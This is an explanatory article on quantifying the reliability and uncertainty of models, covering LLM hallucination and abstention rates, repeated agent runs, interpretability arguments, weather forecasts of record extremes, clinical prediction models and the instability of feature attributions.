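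### Confident errors in commercial models

Independent tests show large differences between developers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, so it answered about 37% wrongly and abstained on about 6%.

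All three developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The gap between the three still suggests that training and design choices strongly affect how often a capable model abstains.

Stated confidence can be uninformative even when a model is fairly accurate. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that ChatGPT-5 scored 78.8% after a correction for lucky guesses. The correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was −0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a doctor could not have used the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

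### Long tasks and repeated runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search. Its confidence in single steps is a poor guide to how often it completes the whole task, because a small error in the confidence for each step becomes a large error for the task. If 20 independent steps must all succeed, a success rate of 97% per step gives an overall rate of 54%, while 95% per step gives only 36%.

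Repeating the whole task avoids this problem but, as with slow simulations, can take a long time. Answering a trivia question ten times may take seconds, but ten attempts at a four-hour task take 40 hours.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, an extended version of a 2025 workshop paper, Kher, Wu and colleagues measured how far a model's score in a single run can be from its average success rate. They tested GPT-5.4-nano with web search on 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In one run, it answered 17 questions correctly, or 63%. Repeated runs gave a posterior for the average success rate centred on 54%.

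The difference is about two and a half questions, which could easily be chance in a single run. Also, the model always chose the most probable token in the single run but drew tokens at random in the repeated runs. The experiment therefore shows that a score from one run can be off by nearly 10 percentage points, but not that single runs generally score too high.

The difference was much larger for reliability. The agent succeeded on 17 of the questions in the single run, but the repeated runs suggest that it probably had a success rate above 90% on only 6 of them. Kher and colleagues also found that a single run can underestimate a model. In a benchmark of simulated household tasks, another model failed 4 of 15 tasks in a single run but completed two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts.

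Establishing high reliability takes many runs. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, ten successes in ten attempts still leave a 31% chance that the true rate is below 90%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 28 successes in a row, which means 112 hours of runs for a four-hour task.

Repeated runs matter most when a single failure would do serious harm. For a set of 100 harmful requests, Kher and colleagues estimate a 90% probability that GPT-4o-mini refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time. Such a request would get a harmful answer on almost every attempt, even though the model reliably refuses most of the others.

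Testers can save some computing by choosing each run according to the results so far. Kher and colleagues propose a method that updates the posterior for each question after every run, then repeats the question expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. On the two agent benchmarks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than repeating every question equally often. It saved few runs on the harmful requests when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, because most of the requests were close enough to that threshold to need many runs.

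## Interpretability and the assessment of a model's reliability

Repeated runs and held-out cases show how often a model is right, but not which assumptions its answers rest on. Some researchers argue that nobody can judge a model's reliability without knowing those assumptions. If so, quantifying uncertainty properly requires interpretability, and the two goals do not compete.

### An effect with its own interval

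Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has one parameter for each input:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome and p/(1 − p) is its odds. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e^b₁ if the other inputs stay the same.

Suppose a hospital operates on 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers, and 30 of the smokers and 14 of the non-smokers get an infection. With smoking as the only input, the estimate of b₁ is

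ln((30/70) / (14/86)) = 0.97

and its standard error is

√(1/30 + 1/70 + 1/14 + 1/86) = 0.36

The 90% interval is 0.97 ± 1.645 × 0.36, or about 0.37 to 1.56. The odds of infection are therefore an estimated 2.6 times as high for smokers, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.8.

Now suppose that more of the smokers have diabetes:

| | Infections among smokers | Infections among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
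| With diabetes | 25 of 50 | 5 of 10 |
| Without diabetes | 5 of 50 | 9 of 90 |

The risk is 50% with diabetes and 10% without it, whether or not the patient smokes. When the hospital adds diabetes to the regression, the estimate for smoking falls from 2.6 to 1.0, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.1. The first interval was misleading because the original regression compared smokers with non-smokers as if they were otherwise alike. But the model had so few inputs that a doctor could have noticed diabetes was missing.

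An additive model replaces each straight-line term with a curve, so the risk can rise slowly up to age 70 and steeply afterwards. Each curve has its own uncertainty band, and the band for age widens where there are few patients.

A deep network has no single parameter for smoking. The smoking input passes through many weights that also process other inputs, and symmetries between weights mean that the same weight can have a different role after retraining. An analyst can change a patient from smoker to non-smoker and see how the predicted risk changes, but has to retrain the network many times or approximate its posterior to estimate an uncertainty interval for that change.

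### Scorzato's argument

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) starts from the premise that every error estimate rests on assumptions. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and their predictions for the next case can take any value. For example, one curve through the farmer's five harvests predicts 0 tonnes at 6 units of fertiliser, and another predicts 50. Both curves fit the data, so only assumptions can rule out either one.

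Scientists can usually state their assumptions briefly. A physics-based simulation may take millions of operations, but a few equations determine them, and evidence from other fields constrains many of the parameters. Scorzato therefore counts such a model as interpretable even if nobody could do the calculation by hand.

Nobody has found a similarly short description for deep networks. Their predictions can depend on the starting weights, the training data and small details of the training process, and researchers cannot say in general which of these details are harmless. Scorzato concludes that all of them belong on the list of assumptions. Logistic regression has a much shorter list because the data determine its best parameters uniquely. Random forests, which average many decision trees, fall in between because they are sensitive to some details of training but have clearly defined inputs.

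When a model is complex, it is hard to decide which other models are reasonable alternatives. A posterior gives probabilities to the models within a chosen class, but it cannot justify the choice of class. Researchers in established sciences tend to agree on the alternatives, which are roughly the models that best combine simplicity with accuracy. But countless small changes to a deep network produce alternatives that are no more complex than the original. The uncertainty is therefore hard to define, and calculating it also takes a lot of computing.

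Success on test data predicts future success only if future cases resemble the test cases. Scorzato concludes that statistics alone cannot establish reliability and that people also need to be able to review a model's assumptions. This is not an objection to using a neural network to suggest new drugs, for example, because laboratory tests then provide evidence of whether the drugs work.

The argument separates short models from long ones more clearly than science from machine learning. CovidSim, a conventional simulation, has 940 inputs, and few people could review all of its assumptions. Scorzato's requirement may also be too strict for some purposes. A hospital that only wants a network's average error rate doesn't need to list the network's starting weights if retraining from different ones barely changes that rate.

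### Trust based on a record of success

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and people could likewise come to trust a model because it succeeds under varied tests. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls this view computational reliabilism: people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm tends to give true outputs. Evidence that it does can come from its performance in tests, its fit with established science, and scrutiny by other researchers, none of which requires tracing how the algorithm reached a particular answer.

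Randomised trials can provide such evidence. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* (Ratti and Zuchowski) discusses a breast-screening trial that assigned women either to two human readers or to one human reader with AI support. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and caused no more false alarms. Patients can benefit from the higher detection rate even if nobody understands how the network works.

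Ratti and Zuchowski argue that developers should record the users, equipment and input data for which a model has proved reliable, just as a drug trial supports a drug only at certain doses and for certain patients. They acknowledge that opacity makes some failures hard to foresee. If a model diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms and the virus mutates, doctors can anticipate the problem only if they know which symptoms the model uses. Otherwise they may discover it only from wrong diagnoses.

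Durán does not consider accuracy sufficient either. In 2016, two researchers trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted or wanted people from others. It scored about 95% on their measure of accuracy, which fell to 48%, as expected, when they assigned the labels at random. Durán still rejects the system, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and facial features alone give no grounds for calling someone a criminal. Making that objection requires knowing which inputs the network uses and what its output is supposed to mean. Durán's position is therefore closer to Scorzato's than a simple appeal to past success would be.

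A model's overall accuracy is also a limited guide when the model and a doctor disagree about one patient, because a model that is right more often than the doctor overall may still be worse for patients with a rare disease. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the rule that the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable, and concludes that computational reliabilism cannot yet resolve such conflicts.

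### Record-breaking weather and new hospitals

Record-breaking weather is a good test of both positions because it lies outside past experience. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three learned models that each give a single forecast. Most of them beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on average, but all of them did worse on record heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast lengths. Their errors grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation, the kind of failure that good average performance can hide.

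Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, dispute the comparison. Learned models that give a single forecast average the possible outcomes. If 38 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, such a model forecasts 40 °C, which is below a record of 41 °C, whereas an ensemble could show the 50% chance of breaking the record.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using heat records from 2022:

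| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Observed records / forecast records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen, based on GenCast | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

A ratio of 1 in the last column means that the ensemble predicted the right number of records. Although its equations are well understood, the physics-based ensemble was not well calibrated. It predicted too few records before the standard correction and too many after it.

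Some of the records in this test may not have been new to WeatherNext 2, because the test defined a record as heat above anything seen between 1979 and 2017, and the model was trained on data up to 2021. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting only weather in 2022 that broke records from 1979 to 2021. Four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, still beat the physics-based one for heat and cold at almost every forecast length. As the records became more extreme, their lead grew for heat but shrank for wind.

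These results support judging models by their past performance, since researchers learned how the networks handle unprecedented heat by testing them, without having to understand them. But interpreting the results depended on assumptions, as Scorzato would expect. The assessment of learned models changed once researchers considered what a single forecast represents. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the ranking of single-forecast models can reverse depending on which dataset is treated as the truth. The records of 2022 also do not resolve the problem of making projections for a much warmer climate.

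A model's record at one hospital may not carry over to another either. Epic, a US company, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that patients with sepsis got a higher score than patients without it 76% to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and found 65%. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found 82% to 92% for the second version across four US health systems. Because results varied between institutions and there were many false alarms, that study recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients. Such a test can reveal a drop in performance, but finding the cause usually requires knowing more about the model.

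### Explanations are uncertain too

Developers often try to make a complex model interpretable by calculating how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, one popular method, adds the inputs in different orders and credits each with its average effect on the prediction. Another popular method, LIME, makes many random variations of one case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

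LIME and KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, rely on random sampling, so repeating the calculation can give a different answer. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explained the same 120 cases repeatedly, then altered how the data represented age, for example by grouping ages into bands. The resulting change in age's contribution was larger than the sampling noise in all six conditions tested for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. The rankings of the inputs barely changed, so the noise matters more to someone who reads the exact numbers than to someone who reads only the rankings. Using more samples reduces the noise but requires more computing.

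More samples do not help when equally good models rely on different inputs. If a lender's data include income and debt-to-income ratio, and the two are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income and another a model that relies mainly on the ratio. The two models may make almost the same predictions, but the difference matters because US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the rejection.

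*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can have three desirable properties at once: faithfulness, stability and completeness. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and debt first for the other, a stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking has no ties. A ranking that is complete and faithful to both models must change between them, so it cannot be stable.

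Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68%. They think the true share is probably higher, because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting a case right at its threshold for instability. But the proof applies only where equally good models rank the inputs in opposite orders. If one input predicts much better than another, the ranking can be stable.

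Their remedy is an ensemble of explanations. Suppose that across 25 retrained models, income contributes 0.02 more than debt on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10. The average difference divided by its standard error is

0.02 / (0.10 / √25) = 1.0

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the lender should report a tie. By their formula for ensemble size, ranking the two inputs reliably would take about 68 models. If the inputs are interchangeable, no number of models can rank them reliably.

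Readable models have the same problem. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) examined equally accurate models with different genes in their explanations, including logistic regressions that differ in how strongly they penalise large parameters. SHAP involves no random sampling for logistic regression, so the differences came from the models. A researcher who publishes only one of these models reports a list of genes that partly depends on the chosen penalty. The interval around each gene's effect would not show this dependence, because it is calculated with the penalty fixed.

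Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. If two models each diagnose about 90% of 1,000 patients correctly and their errors are independent, one will be right and the other wrong for about 180 patients. If they make the same errors, they never disagree. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much a patient's diagnosis depends on which model the hospital chose.

Even a stable explanation describes only how the model works, and the world may work differently. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that this is true even if the model's outputs are always right and the explanation is perfectly faithful. For example, one program may add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Their outputs are identical, but a correct description of how one program works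 would be wrong for the other.

Statisticians can test whether an input matters without understanding the whole model. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Complex Models* (Janson, 2024) describes a method that gives each input a "knockoff", an artificial copy with similar statistical properties but no real relationship with the outcome. If an input, such as a gene, has a much larger effect in the fitted model than its knockoff does, its relationship with the outcome is probably real. The method is less useful for two nearly identical inputs, because their knockoffs have to be nearly identical to them.

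### Averaging trees and averaging curves

A decision tree with four levels reaches a prediction after four yes-or-no questions, such as whether a field is sandy. To measure how much the prediction depends on the data, an analyst can fit a hundred trees to random resamples and look at the spread of their predictions. The average of the trees usually predicts better than a single tree, but following it requires answering up to 400 questions.

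The analyst could show people one tree and use the other hundred only to measure the spread of predictions, but that spread would still leave out errors that all the trees share. A conformal interval around the single tree's prediction would measure its total error and keep the tree readable, but it would not show which questions are unstable.

An ensemble of additive models measures uncertainty and remains readable. The average of a hundred additive models is another additive model, in which the curve for age is the average of the hundred age curves. The spread of those curves gives an uncertainty band around the average. For logistic models, the analyst has to average the log-odds rather than the probabilities.

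An additive model can also show where the uncertainty in one prediction comes from. Suppose the standard errors of a patient's log-odds are 0.1 from age, 0.2 from smoking and 0.5 from a rarely used drug. If these errors are independent, the total is

√(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.55

and the drug accounts for 83% of the variance. The hospital would learn most by collecting data on more patients who take the drug. In practice the errors are often correlated, so the calculation also needs their covariances.

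Janson describes a similar method for slow simulations. It uses an emulator to estimate how sensitive the simulation is to one input, and gives an interval that accounts for the difference between the emulator and the simulation. The interval is wider when the emulator is poor, but it is still valid.

### Do readable models lose accuracy?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models often predict as well as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. Part of her reasoning is that if many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Having many such models makes explanations unstable, but if she is right, it also helps someone looking for a readable model.

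The claim does not hold for every table of data. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Dynamic Prediction of Sepsis-Induced Coagulopathy* compared ways of predicting a blood-clotting disorder in patients with sepsis. The table shows how often a patient who developed the disorder got a higher score than one who did not:

| Model | Original database | Separate database |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine-learning model | 86.9% | 84.2% |
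| Compact machine-learning model | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Logistic regression | 74.6% | 66.0% |
| Clinical scoring system | 70.9% | 75.2% |

Logistic regression was much less accurate than the full machine-learning model, and it lost more accuracy on the separate database. The clinical scoring system performed better on that database than on the original data, so simplicity did not determine how well a model generalized to new patients. The comparison only partly tests Rudin's claim because it did not include an additive model with curves, which might have come closer to the full model's accuracy.

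Weather forecasting is another exception if one counts physics-based models as interpretable, as Scorzato does. Wessel and colleagues found that, for temperatures over land three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a 25% better CRPS than the physics-based ensemble. Statistical correction improved the ensemble's score by 14%, but WeatherNext 2's score was still about 13% better.

With images, a model can be simple in form and still be unreadable. A logistic regression on a black-and-white picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from the weight for one pixel. The model also cannot recognise the same cat in another corner of the picture. In a 2021 interview with The Edge Malaysia, a researcher named Evgeniou said that black boxes had little advantage on simpler datasets but were far more accurate on medical images. Since the late 2010s, Rudin and her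 colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data. People can follow those comparisons more easily, but the networks still have millions of weights.

A logistic regression that classifies text by counting words has readable weights, such as a positive one for "good" and a negative one for "bad". It can sort many film reviews correctly, but it has to give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score because they contain the same words. Adding pairs of words as inputs would separate these two phrases, but would also give a person a much longer list of weights to read.
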